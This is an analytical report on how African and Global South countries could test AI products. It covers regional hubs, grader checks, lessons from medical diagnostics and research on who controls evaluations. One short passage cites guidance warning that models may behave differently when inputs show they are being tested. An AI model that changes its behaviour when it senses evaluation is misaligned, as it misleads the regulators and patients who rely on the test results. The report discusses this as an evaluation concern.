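|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Products on sale at home, with short sets of questions in local languages; whether stored guidelines are current; complaints from users | Products that give dangerous answers, and answers its graders cannot agree on |
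| Regional hub | Products sold in several member countries, with larger test sets in shared languages; why a product fails; how well national teams grade | Signs that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Global institute | Dangerous capabilities, and models that need special access or a great deal of computing power | Reports that hubs can use, with confidential details under agreement |

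Suppose Kenya's health regulator has two nurses ask the Kiswahili health chatbot 300 dosing questions, and four of the answers are dangerous. The regulator can suspend the product on that evidence, but it may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the American model, the filter or the stored guidelines. The hub could run the same questions again, changing one part at a time. If the model is at fault, the hub would warn Tanzania and Uganda, where other companies may have built products on it.

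Segun and colleagues also want their institute to evaluate the most advanced models directly. That looks like a lower priority for dangerous capabilities, because members can rely on the British institute's findings. But the British institute is unlikely to test how the chatbot handles a Tanzanian patient's description of labour. Digital Watch reports an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates as "thrown away water", so a system that interprets it literally could miss an emergency.

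**Checking the graders.** The hub could adopt proficiency testing almost unchanged. It would collect old answers from several chatbots, have experienced clinicians grade them, and send them to national teams without the grades. Suppose the clinicians judged 20 of 100 answers dangerous, and a national team catches 14 of those but wrongly flags 2 of the 80 safe ones. The team agrees with the clinicians on 92 of the 100 answers but misses 30% of the dangerous ones. Even a team that marked every answer safe would agree on 80. The hub should therefore report the share of dangerous answers caught separately from overall agreement.

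Twenty dangerous answers is also a small sample, so a team that catches 14 of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The hub could narrow that range by repeating the exercise, or by putting more dangerous answers into each panel than a real chatbot would produce. It could also give the same panel to an automated judge, which would show whether a member can safely use one in its own language.

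The answer key is a bigger difficulty, because clinicians may not agree on how to grade an answer about contraception, whereas a reference laboratory can usually establish whether a strain resists a drug. The hub could have three or more clinicians from different member countries grade each answer separately, and score national teams only on the answers where the clinicians agree. Excluding the disputed answers would make the panel easier than real work, but they would still be useful for training and would show where member countries need different pass marks.

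Auditors often spend months testing a single product and then never use the test again. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning such audits into tests that a trusted organisation keeps and runs on every similar product. Developers submit their models, and the organisation runs the test on its own machines and releases only a summary of the results. Keeping the questions secret is meant to prevent them from ending up in training data.

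Chadda and colleagues built software for this and used it to compare how well three language models recognised personal names common in different languages. They also describe a case in which Facebook's automated moderation did not flag propaganda for the armed group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili. They suspect the system failed to recognise names, although they had no access to it. They propose collecting the missed posts, guarding them, and testing each later system on them. The demonstration shows that the software works but does not yet show that a guarded test has prevented any harm.

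The idea is attractive for a regional hub because the main expense, writing good questions, would be spread over many products and versions. One set of questions on pregnancy and childbirth in Kiswahili could test every health chatbot sold in East Africa. But the questions would be harder to keep secret than in the demonstration. Companies that rent a model cannot hand it over, so the questions would have to pass through the servers of the model's developer, who could record them. The hub could require a contract that forbids keeping the questions, and replace some of them each round. It could then publish the retired ones so that companies can see what their products got wrong.

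### What exists so far

The Network has published tests, while the newer regional and southern bodies have mostly published plans.

Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank, traces the Network to the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The Network launched in the United States in November 2024, with technology envoy Philip Thigo representing Kenya. Its present name replaced "safety" with "measurement", which suits the members' shared work of running joint tests and writing guidance on method. Each government still makes its own decisions. The Network is not a regional laboratory, and it has no public service that would test a chatbot for a regulator in Malawi.

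The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI brings together research and civil-society organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its founders launched it in New Delhi in February 2026 and include Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch lists five projects for the first year:

- multilingual benchmarks
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
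- guidelines for government purchasing
- evaluation methods, with a focus on effects on jobs
- a study of whether existing AI tools serve clinicians

These would fill gaps, and a network like this can criticise governments more freely than an intergovernmental body can. But the network cannot make a company submit a product, and it launched without a shared laboratory.

Eswatini's centre is closer to a laboratory, at least in its plans. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre to Boost African Standards* (2026) reports that the country's standards authority and AICE Africa launched it on 27 October 2026. It will first modernise the authority's internal operations, then offer training and services to industry. The testing laboratory is still a proposal, and the centre cannot offer certification until it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. It plans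 to use two international standards, which cover how organisations manage AI and its risks. A company could meet both and still sell a chatbot that gets malaria doses wrong, so the centre will also need to test products.

The largest and vaguest proposal is for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, to evaluate AI through a joint body. Whitehead's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* (2026) reports that South Africa's president wants such a body. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African think tank SAIIA, describes pooling among these countries as the only credible way to reduce dependence on foreign owners of AI infrastructure. BRICS could afford a serious laboratory, but it has no common language or legal system, and China is home to major developers whose models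 the laboratory would have to test.

Asia has two other arrangements. Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to promote a regional AI safety network. Singapore, a member, already tests models, so the network could build on its laboratory's experience. India debated whether to have an institute. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters hoped that an institute on India's own terms would encourage other countries in the Global South to follow. In January 2025 the government announced a national institute with a central hub that works with universities and other partners. This design could also suit a region, though the institute serves only India.

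At the New Delhi launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. Poor coordination has already caused problems in health services. According to *Practical recommendations for strengthening national and regional laboratory networks in Africa*, separate laboratories for HIV competed with others for resources and did not improve the system as a whole. Far fewer people can evaluate an AI system in Kiswahili than can work as laboratory technicians, so five networks could easily recruit the same people.

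### Who hosts, who pays and who accepts the result

A host country gains jobs, expertise and influence over what the laboratory tests. Kenya is an obvious candidate in Africa because it belongs to the Network and has a permanent team. South Africa has argued for a larger role for developing countries in writing AI rules, but SAIIA reports that in April 2026 its government withdrew a draft AI policy after at least six of the 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated. Staff in a single host country would also know some languages much better than others. The tuberculosis projects are a better model because they have one laboratory in English-speaking Uganda and another in French-speaking Benin. An AI hub could similarly have two or three sites, each responsible for the languages spoken nearby.

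Governments also use AI, which may be the more serious problem with hosting. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about police facial recognition in Uganda and surveillance cameras in Zimbabwe. A laboratory that answers only to governments might test foreign chatbots diligently and never test the cameras. *Regional Initiatives in Support of Surveillance in East Africa* describes a precedent in a disease surveillance network, where fewer institutions, especially universities, took part once health ministries began deciding who attended meetings. New delegates also kept reopening matters that earlier meetings had settled. Orembo's demand for civil society inside the institute would help much more if these groups had fixed seats and a right to refer systems for testing than if they attended by an invitation that a minister could withdraw.

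The cost looks manageable if countries share it. Brazil's initial $7 million for trust and safety, split equally among the African Union's 55 members, comes to about $130,000 a year each. But members would have a reason not to pay, because a published warning about a chatbot helps every country that reads it, whether or not it contributed. The hub could reserve some services for paying members, such as training, grading panels and tests of products they choose. Fees from companies could cover part of the rest, as long as the companies do not pick the tester or the questions. Donors will probably have to fund the start, and the record in medicine gives members good reason to agree before the first grant how they will replace donor money.

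Governments sometimes accept a shared body's judgement. A service owned by the Southern African Development Community, a group of neighbouring states, accredits Tanzania's medical laboratories. The health ministry first runs a mock assessment, and one of its officers handles the laboratories' dealings with the service. But the service only judges whether a laboratory works competently, and leaves decisions about patients and products to others.

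An AI hub could likewise start by certifying that a national team grades reliably, and add product reports later. Tanzania could then read a Kenyan team's report on the chatbot knowing how often that team catches dangerous answers, and have its own nurses check a sample. The check would still matter even though the two countries share a language, because Nairobi patients often mix Kiswahili with English and a Tanzanian patient may phrase the same complaint differently.

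## Giving regulators and civil society tools they can run themselves

A regional hub can only test the products that people send it. Another approach is to give cheap tools to the people closest to the problem, such as a county health office or a patients' group, who can use them without a laboratory. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) favour open-source testing software because researchers can use it to design and run a complete evaluation without first building their own infrastructure.

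### Why a weaker test can find more

A less accurate medical test can be the better choice if it reaches more people. In Tanzania, a laboratory test for syphilis that misses no infections is realistically available to only 30 to 40% of the population. A rapid strip that misses one infection in ten can be used at every level of the health system, so it can give a correct diagnosis to as many as 81%.

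The same arithmetic could apply to AI. Suppose a regional hub catches 95% of the dangerous health chatbots it tests, but has time to test only a fifth of those on sale. County offices with a simple test catch 60%, but can test four-fifths of them. The hub would find 19% of the dangerous chatbots on sale, and the county offices would find 48%.

This only works if false alarms do little harm. A pregnant woman with a false positive for syphilis gets one unnecessary dose of penicillin, while a missed infection can cause a stillbirth. But a county office that wrongly suspends a chatbot may leave patients with no advice, so it would want a second test before acting.

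A cheap test also needs funding and organised support to become widely used. Rapid HIV tests cost about a dollar, and in 2014 they reached as many as 150 million people in 129 low- and middle-income countries. Rapid syphilis tests cost no more and take the same three steps, yet sub-Saharan countries that greatly expanded HIV testing in pregnancy screened only about 30% of pregnant women for syphilis. Syphilis testing had far less donor support than HIV testing, and far less help from national programmes to train staff and keep clinics supplied.

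### From ASSURED to a checklist for AI tools

In 2003 a WHO programme on tropical diseases published criteria for an ideal diagnostic test in poor countries, known as ASSURED: affordable, sensitive (few missed infections), specific (few false alarms), user-friendly, rapid and robust, equipment-free, and deliverable to the people who need it. A user-friendly test takes two or three steps and requires little training. A rapid test gives a result in 15 to 60 minutes, so treatment can start during the same visit, and a robust one survives heat, humidity and rough transport.

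Diagnostics researchers later added two criteria to ASSURED, making it REASSURED. *Real-time connectivity* means that results quickly reach the people who decide on treatment or watch for outbreaks. *Ease of specimen collection* favours samples such as saliva that health workers can take without a needle.

Each criterion suggests something that a buyer could check before adopting an AI testing tool. The thresholds below are only examples.

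| Criterion | Requirement for an AI testing tool | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time connectivity | The tool sends each failure, with the date and product version, to a body that compares reports | Conversations can reveal a patient's illness, so the office may not be free to send them |
| Ease of specimen collection | A tester can collect answers from the product as its users have it, without the company's help | The tester's messages may differ from those of real patients |
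| Affordable | The office can pay for a full run on every new version | The company under test may set the price of each question |
| Sensitive | The tool catches at least 90% of the dangerous answers in a set that experts have graded | The set contains only kinds of failure that somebody already knows about |
| Specific | It wrongly flags no more than 5% of the safe answers | Experts may disagree about which answers are safe |
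| User-friendly | A nurse can run the test after a day's training, and a second nurse gets the same result | A strip shows a line or no line, but a score needs interpretation |
| Rapid and robust | The result arrives before the decision, and a lost connection does not spoil the run | The product may answer the same question differently an hour later |
| Equipment-free | The tool runs on an ordinary phone or laptop | The model usually runs on somebody else's servers |
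| Deliverable | The office can get the tool in its working language, with updates and someone to call | Copying software is almost free, but writing good questions in another language is not |

Sensitivity is the hardest property of a diagnostic kit to reproduce in an AI evaluation tool. The maker of a malaria kit can try it on blood that contains a known number of parasites. An AI evaluation tool might find 18 of 20 wrong doses that experts planted to test it and still miss bad advice about contraception, which the experts didn't think to include.

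Easy-to-use tools can also make buyers overconfident. In one South African study, health workers performed only 3% of rapid HIV tests correctly. Not every mistake changes the result, but even a three-step test evidently needs training and supervision. An AI evaluation tool that shows a single number on a green or red background would encourage the same overconfidence.

Equipment has become more acceptable in medical testing. Some sealed, automated machines need only two or three minutes of a health worker's time, and many can send their results automatically. A website that runs AI safety evaluations could similarly suit a county office, as long as the office knows who operates the site and what happens if they stop.

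### What existing tools ask of their users

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 AI audit tools, counting documents and services as well as software, and draws on interviews with 35 people who build or use them. Roughly 190 of the tools help auditors set standards, and many of these are statements of principle or checklists. About 120 measure a system's performance. Only about 45 help to discover harms, about 14 help people campaign for changes, and two help auditors explain their results to a wider audience. A patients' group looking for tools will therefore find plenty of checklists, but little help in choosing which product to examine or deciding what to do with the findings.

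Price does not seem to be the main obstacle, since 78% of the tools were free and open-source. The practitioners complained more about the work that free tools leave to their users. A journalist who scrapes data from websites said templates exist but need customising and then "break all the time". A government auditor said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a data set mean and whether it makes sense to combine them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for that job.

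Twenty-two of the 27 interviews were with people in North America and five were with people in Europe. The search for tools was mostly in English, and trial searches with African keywords and on the Chinese search engine Baidu found no additional tools, so the catalogue probably misses tools from other regions. The complaints about upkeep probably apply more widely, though, because a county office has even less staff time for repairs than an American newsroom.

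*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires no code and consists mostly of interviews. An outside evaluator identifies and interviews the people who commissioned, designed, built and installed a system, those who use it and those it affects. The evaluator also collects documents and data, then grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means that the evaluator did not get enough access to judge, so a civil-society group would have something to publish even if a company refused to cooperate.

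The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency, interviewing 11 people. The method turned up problems, including that the company had built its tool without properly consulting the intended users. The company never put the tool into service. But some people without a technical background struggled with the questions, and one user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

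Kim and colleagues intend the method for trained professionals, so these difficulties do not count heavily against it, but they suggest that a volunteer could not simply download it and start. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers ran both trials themselves and collected no data on how well either system worked. Six outside experts were mostly positive, but they based their judgments on a ten-minute presentation. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

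NAAIMES names two software packages for testing a model directly: Inspect, built by the British institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both come with many public benchmarks, send the questions to a model, handle errors and record the results. Website auditors often use Selenium, free software that operates a web browser automatically, so that one person can pose as many different users.

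| | Inspect and Moonshot | Selenium | Kim and colleagues' interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Setting up software, and adapting code for a new kind of test | Programming for each website | Auditing experience, but no code |
| Connection | Needed throughout for a rented model; an open-weight model can run offline | Needed throughout | Needed only to reach people at a distance |
| Languages | The user must supply questions in languages that the benchmarks lack | The user must be able to judge what the website returns | The evaluator must translate the questions and put them in plain words |
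| Running cost | Use of the model, and of any automated judge | Mostly staff time | One to two hours for each interview, plus the analysis |
| Upkeep | New questions when old ones leak or become too easy | Repairs when a website changes | Revision as ways of building AI change |

None of these is much like a malaria kit. The closest equivalent for the Kiswahili health chatbot might be a phone, 50 prepared messages about doses, and a sheet with the correct answers. If 5% of the chatbot's dosing answers were dangerous, a nurse who sent all 50 messages would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% were dangerous, the chance would fall to 39%. The kit could therefore expose a chatbot that often gives dangerous answers, but a clean result wouldn't show that a chatbot is safe.

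Another advantage of phone messages is that a misspelt question from an ordinary number probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than a benchmark does. NAAIMES warns that such clues in the input may change how a model behaves.

### Testing on a small budget

NAAIMES wrote its guidance for outside evaluators, including new ones, who run existing tests with automatic grading. Following it takes a lot of work. Evaluators should explain why a benchmark represents what they want to measure, and inspect its questions by hand where possible. They should ask each question several times, keep complete logs of answers and grades, report the uncertainty in their results, and read transcripts to look for faults that the total score hides. For example, a model that refuses a question may get the same mark as one that answers it wrongly.

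This is sensible advice, but two people in a county office could not follow all of it. It leaves open which items they should put first and whether a test adapted to use less computing power still counts as good practice. It also does not cover writing new tests, which anyone working in Kiswahili will probably have to do. Logs and transcripts look like the best place for a small office to start, because reading 30 answers takes an afternoon and a regional hub can use a complete log to grade the answers again later.

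The guidance also gives a reason not to automate everything. Evaluators who rely on automatic grading tend to end up testing whatever a machine can score easily. A program can check whether the chatbot gave the right number of tablets, but it can less easily judge whether a frightened parent would have understood the answer.

Ireri and colleagues suggest *tiered testing* to save money. Small, cheap models handle most cases, and only the difficult ones go to an expensive model. They estimate that using an expensive model costs $6,000 a month, but their own inputs give $500. HIV testing works in a similar way. A very sensitive test picks out everyone who might be infected, and a more specific one then checks the positives.

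Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 answers from the chatbot, of which 60 are dangerous. A small model flags 300 answers, including 54 of the dangerous ones. A larger model narrows these to 80, including 49 of the dangerous ones. Clinicians then read 80 answers instead of 3,000, but they never see 11 of the dangerous ones. The small model removes most of the answers, and the later steps can't recover any dangerous ones it misses, so it should flag too many rather than too few.

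The evaluator would not know about those 11. Clinicians could read 150 of the 2,700 answers that the small model passed, but even if all 150 were safe, more than 50 of the rest could still be dangerous. The evaluator would learn more by hiding 30 known dangerous answers among the 3,000 and counting how many reach the clinicians. This check matters most in languages where the small model is weak. Ireri and colleagues recommend tiered testing but do not report a trial of it.

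Another recommendation is to compress open-weight models so that they run on consumer hardware. This is reasonable for an automated judge. But if patients use the full version of a model, the evaluator should test that version, because a compressed copy may behave differently.

Where local data are scarce, Ireri and colleagues propose having an advanced model invent realistic African scenarios. This is much faster than collecting real ones, but the model will leave out local phrases that were not in its training data. Invented scenarios would be more useful as drafts for a local midwife to correct. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that a very local test may arrive after the decision has been made, while a quick one may only partly reflect local conditions.

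Besides grading answers, language models can improve prompts and search transcripts for cheating or refusals, according to NAAIMES. An AI agent could also write the code for a test, so an office may no longer need a programmer. But people have to check a sample of the searches, as they do with an automated judge's grades. The office also still needs a nurse who can recognise a wrong dose, and someone who notices when the program has counted blank replies as safe.

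### How WHO tested the malaria tests

Buyers also need to know whether a tool works. Buyers of malaria test kits, which detect proteins from the parasite in a drop of blood, faced this problem. The kits appeared in the early 1990s in markets with little regulation, and their quality varied widely. According to *Keep the quality high*, regulators in the affected countries were too weak to identify bad kits and deal with them. WHO and FIND, a non-profit organisation for diagnostics, set up a central programme to test the kits.

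*A review of the WHO malaria rapid diagnostic test product testing programme* (Cunningham, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes how the programme tested kits. A manufacturer sent in more than 1,000 kits from two production batches. Laboratory staff first tried them on 20 samples of cultured parasites and stopped testing products that performed poorly. They tested the rest on about 100 blood samples with the deadliest species of parasite, 35 with another common species, and 100 with no malaria. Half of the malaria-free samples contained other infections or substances that might cause a false result.

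A product got credit for a sample only if all four kits, two from each batch, detected the parasites at a low concentration. A product whose kits each detected the parasites 90% of the time would therefore score only about 66% (0.9⁴). WHO published the results for each product and, from 2012, recommended buying only those that scored at least 75%, with fewer than 10% false positives and fewer than 5% invalid results.

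The programme carried out 332 product evaluations in eight rounds between 2008 and 2018. The share of products that met all the criteria rose from 11 of 41 in the first round to 27 of 34 in the last. Products that manufacturers chose to resubmit had improved significantly. But when WHO made retesting compulsory every five years, manufacturers sent back only 19 of the 98 products that came due, and those 19 had become slightly worse at detecting the deadliest parasite. WHO removed the others from its list. So some of the rise probably came from weak products dropping out.

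Buyers seem to have used the results. Incardona, Serra-Casas and colleagues (2017), in *Global survey of malaria rapid diagnostic test (RDT) sales*, collected sales figures from 32 manufacturers. Products that met WHO's criteria made up 83% of sales in 2011 and 93% in 2014, while total sales more than doubled. FIND commissioned the survey. It had no comparison group, so the programme may not explain all of the rise in their share.

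Pharmacies and private clinics went on buying kits that had failed the criteria or had never been through the programme. These kits rose from 22% of private-sector sales in 2011 to 39% in 2014, but made up only 5% of public-sector sales over the whole period.

AI testing tools have nothing comparable. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. A central programme could try each tool on the kind of graded panel that a regional hub would use to check its members. Two testers could each run the tool twice, and it would get credit only for failures found in all four runs. That would penalise tools whose results depend on luck or on who is using them.

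Such a programme would mainly help ministries and donors, which can require a pass before they buy a tool. A patients' group that downloads a free tool is more like a private pharmacy, since nobody checks its choice. Publishing the scores next to the download link might help a little. The programme would also have to keep testing as the tools change. WHO and FIND checked individual production batches as well as products, and Incardona and colleagues estimated that these checks covered 70% of the market. *Ten Years of Universal Testing* reports that buyers now arrange them only case by case.

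### A better test and the same number of deaths

A good test may still change little for patients. In 2011 South Africa decided to replace the microscope with Xpert as its first test for tuberculosis. Xpert is an automated machine that detects the bacteria's DNA. It finds more cases than the microscope and also identifies resistance to an important drug. The country introduced Xpert nationally in stages, so researchers could compare laboratories that got the machine early with those that got it later.

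*Xpert MTB/RIF versus sputum microscopy as the initial diagnostic test for tuberculosis* (Churchyard, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of this trial, called XTEND. The researchers randomly assigned 20 laboratories to Xpert or microscopy and followed 4,656 adults from two clinics served by each laboratory. Six months later, 3.9% of the Xpert group and 5.0% of the microscopy group had died. But the Xpert patients were somewhat healthier at the start. After adjustment for this, their risk of death was 1.10 times that of the microscopy group (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.62).

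That interval is consistent with a 25% reduction in deaths and with a large increase. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of deaths, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. *Impact of a multicomponent strategy including decentralized molecular testing for tuberculosis* calls the earlier evidence on Xpert and mortality inconclusive, which fairly describes XTEND.

The other figures help explain why the effect was not large. After adjustment, about 49% more people tested positive with Xpert, but almost the same proportion of each group started treatment. Nurses and doctors had already been treating many patients on suspicion. In the microscopy group, 35% of those treated had no laboratory confirmation, compared with 22% in the Xpert group. So the machine seems to have confirmed cases that staff would have treated anyway. Across both groups, 16% of people with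 a positive result had not started treatment within 28 days.

Distance from the laboratory was probably not the main reason. Churchyard and colleagues point to another trial, in four African countries, where clinics ran Xpert on site and gave results the same day. After 56 days, 43% of the Xpert patients had started treatment, compared with 42% of the others, and the Xpert patients were no less ill. Everyone in that trial had access to X-rays, so doctors again had other grounds for treating people.

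The value of an AI evaluation tool depends on what would happen without it. If a regulator already suspends chatbots based on complaints, a better test may mostly confirm its decisions. That has some value, since a company is more likely to contest a suspension based on only two complaints. But even a very good test has no effect if nobody acts on the results. If a regulator only has the staff to deal with eight dangerous products, a county office that finds 15 instead of 10 will not protect more patients.

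Tests help more when they remove steps between a finding and a response. At the largest maternity hospital in Lima, a rapid test reduced the number of visits pregnant women needed to complete syphilis screening and treatment from six to one. An AI testing tool could fill in the regulator's complaint form, attach the transcript, and send both to the official who can suspend the product, so that a nurse who found a wrong dose would not have to write a report.

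## Controlling the means of testing

A county office with a free testing tool still sends its questions to a model on somebody else's machines, and the owner can raise the price, replace the model or close the account. Some people in Africa therefore want control of testing as well as tools. Omelo writes in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that one aim of Eswatini's new centre is to reduce dependence on outside assessments. The Business & Financial Times' *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026) urges African governments and businesses to build the capacity to evaluate AI independently.

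Adan and colleagues make the most developed argument of this kind. They hold that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give people the power to run one. Kenyan experts can write questions, grade answers and appear as authors of the report, and still be unable to test the next model. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, and think extra resources would not close it if outsiders kept setting the terms.

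### Four questions about an evaluation

To find out who controls an evaluation, Adan and colleagues ask about power, access, adequacy and independence.

*Power* has two parts. *Design authority* is the power to decide what to test, what measures to use, and how to score the results. It includes both setting the rules and supplying tasks or languages under rules set by others, but the second is a much weaker position. For example, a nurse can write fifty questions about malaria doses without any say in whether a nearly correct dose counts as a pass. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the computing power, data, money and model access the test depends on.

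*Access* covers which evaluators may use a model, for how long, and whether they run it themselves or only see answers that someone else collected. *Adequacy* means that the test is rigorous and suits the place where its results are meant to be used. *Independence* means that evaluators can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue with later models without anyone's approval.

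The two parts of power combine into four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who holds design authority | Who holds infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | The fetal ultrasound study, for which African hospitals collected scans from 120 patients and a Spanish team did the rest |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or nobody | IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support |
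| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained and tested its own small language model on free Microsoft credits |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise that Britain led |

The hospitals would need a say in the research before more computing power would help them much. The IrokoBench team already had a say but needed reliable resources.

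### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately coded each project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Projects with authority over design but not infrastructure were never more than partially independent. Only two projects rated high, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by a South African team that built a data set called SAfriSenti.

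Sunbird's study, *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (Akera, Nafula and colleagues, 2025), adapted Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser, to Kinyarwanda using eight amounts of recorded speech, from one hour to about 1,400, and tested each version on the same 1,000 recordings. The word error rate fell from 44% for unmodified Whisper to 12.5% with 50 hours of speech and 7.1% with the largest amount. The researchers had their own copy of the model, so OpenAI could not stop them from repeating the test. The eight training runs add up to about 86 hours of computing, which is modest. Adan and colleagues put the total at about 20 GPU-hours, but that is roughly the length of the longest single run.

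Mabokela, Primus and Celik (2025) built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 100,000 tweets in five Southern African languages. In *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models*, they used it to adapt existing models and compare how well the models recognised positive and negative opinions. The team had university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers to label tweets, but no dedicated funding.

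*AfroBench* and *Uhura* controlled the design of their tests but not the infrastructure used to run them. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 data sets covering 64 African languages. The team spent about $2,500 each on testing GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and $1,200 on a service that hosts open models. Google and OpenAI supplied credits, but cost still limited which models the team could include.

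For *Uhura*, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) had professional translators translate two English tests, one on school science and one on common misconceptions, into six African languages. OpenAI supported the work on the data sets and provided credits, and three of the co-authors worked there. Even so, the team left OpenAI's o1-preview out of a follow-up experiment because it cost too much to run.

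These contrasts fit the argument, but much of the difference may come from whether the model was open or closed. The Sunbird and SAfriSenti teams tested models that they had adapted themselves, so they needed no company's permission. Ojo and colleagues and Bayes and colleagues also tested closed commercial models, which outsiders cannot run on their own machines whatever their budget. A larger grant would have paid for more tests of GPT-4o, but OpenAI could still have withdrawn the model. None of the twelve projects had an African team test a closed model with high independence, which a Kenyan regulator may well have to do.

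The coding of who led each project is also debatable. Adan and colleagues treat AfroBench and Uhura as African-led because Masakhane, a grassroots community of researchers on African languages, organised them, but most of AfroBench's authors worked at Canadian universities. Bayes and colleagues, who developed Uhura, thank OpenAI staff for discussions that helped shape their research, so "African-led" seems generous for a test whose development OpenAI supported. The coding of SAfriSenti's infrastructure is debatable too. Adan and colleagues count data as infrastructure, and SAfriSenti's tweets came through an academic access scheme that Twitter controlled.

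### Credits that run out

Only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power, according to a UN Development Programme figure that Adan and colleagues cite. Many researchers fill the gap with free credits from AI and cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic grant access project by project, and Amazon's research credits last twelve months. None of the programmes that Adan and colleagues reviewed renews long-term access automatically, and the commercial ones don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. The IrokoBench team had to obtain support from five sources, each with its own application and end date.

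Short-term credits are a poor basis for monitoring, because a team may have none left when the next model appears. AfroBench has nevertheless continued. Ojo and colleagues made a cheaper version with seven tasks and 14 African languages, and later added four models, including GPT-4.1. A colleague who was not an author supplied the results for two of them. This is a good sign for small, reusable tests, but a regulator could hardly rely on such favours.

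Dependence might also affect what researchers report. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people who rely on a company may avoid findings that could endanger their access. They record no case of a provider cutting off one of the twelve teams over an unwelcome result. Bayes and colleagues reported that every model, including OpenAI's, did worse in African languages than in English. That is reassuring about this one paper, but it can't rule out self-censorship, which would mostly keep researchers from asking certain questions at all.

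Adan and colleagues count foundation grants as under the evaluator's control while they last, but company credits as only partly under its control. This makes sense as a judgement about conflicts of interest, since a foundation usually has no model to sell. Grants do less to keep testing going, however. Adan and colleagues say that a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for Sunbird's GPUs, though Akera and colleagues do not mention it in their acknowledgements. Sunbird would need another grant to keep testing new models.

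### Who did what in the joint tests

The African projects might simply reflect a shortage of money. To check, Adan and colleagues coded the role of all ten Network members in three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the last exercise, which leaves 29 records. Seven of these contain no documented role, because the pilot's report names only its three leaders, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which also ran the models. The later reports give more detail:

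| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language tests and ran models | Led the fraud and data-leak tests and ran models |
| Britain | Led the cybersecurity tests and ran models | Same as in February |
| Japan | Helped lead the language tests and ran models | Translated tasks and graded answers |
| Australia | Ran models | Ran models and proposed measures |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity test and graded answers | Supplied tasks and ran models |
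| South Korea | Translated tests and graded answers | Ran models and graded answers |
| European Union | Commented on the analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Translated tests and graded answers | Translated tasks and graded answers |
| Kenya | Graded answers | Wrote fraud tasks and graded answers |
| United States | Commented on the analysis | Did not take part |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of work in February 2025. Singapore ran two open-weight models in ten languages, wrote the guide for human graders and led the analysis. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

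Kenya went beyond grading in the July exercise. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and simulated tools for the agents to use. These made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks, and the rest came from existing test sets. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks along with everyone else's and supplied the guides for grading them. France tried a different model and rewrote the automated judge's instructions, and South Korea compared models of different sizes, but there is still no record of Kenya running a model.

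Canada, which worked on Cantonese and Farsi, was in much the same position. Adan and colleagues take this as a sign that both money and the way members organise joint tests matter.

The European Union is the only example of running tests without designing them, and it is a weak one. Seah and colleagues write that each institute running the cybersecurity tests then varied different settings. Adan and colleagues count such variations as design work for South Korea but not for the EU.

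### Problems with the evidence

The main result about the African projects follows almost entirely from how Adan and colleagues define their terms. They rate independence as partial when a team controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that others can withdraw. A high rating also requires control of execution. A team with design authority alone therefore cannot rate above partial, however well its work goes.

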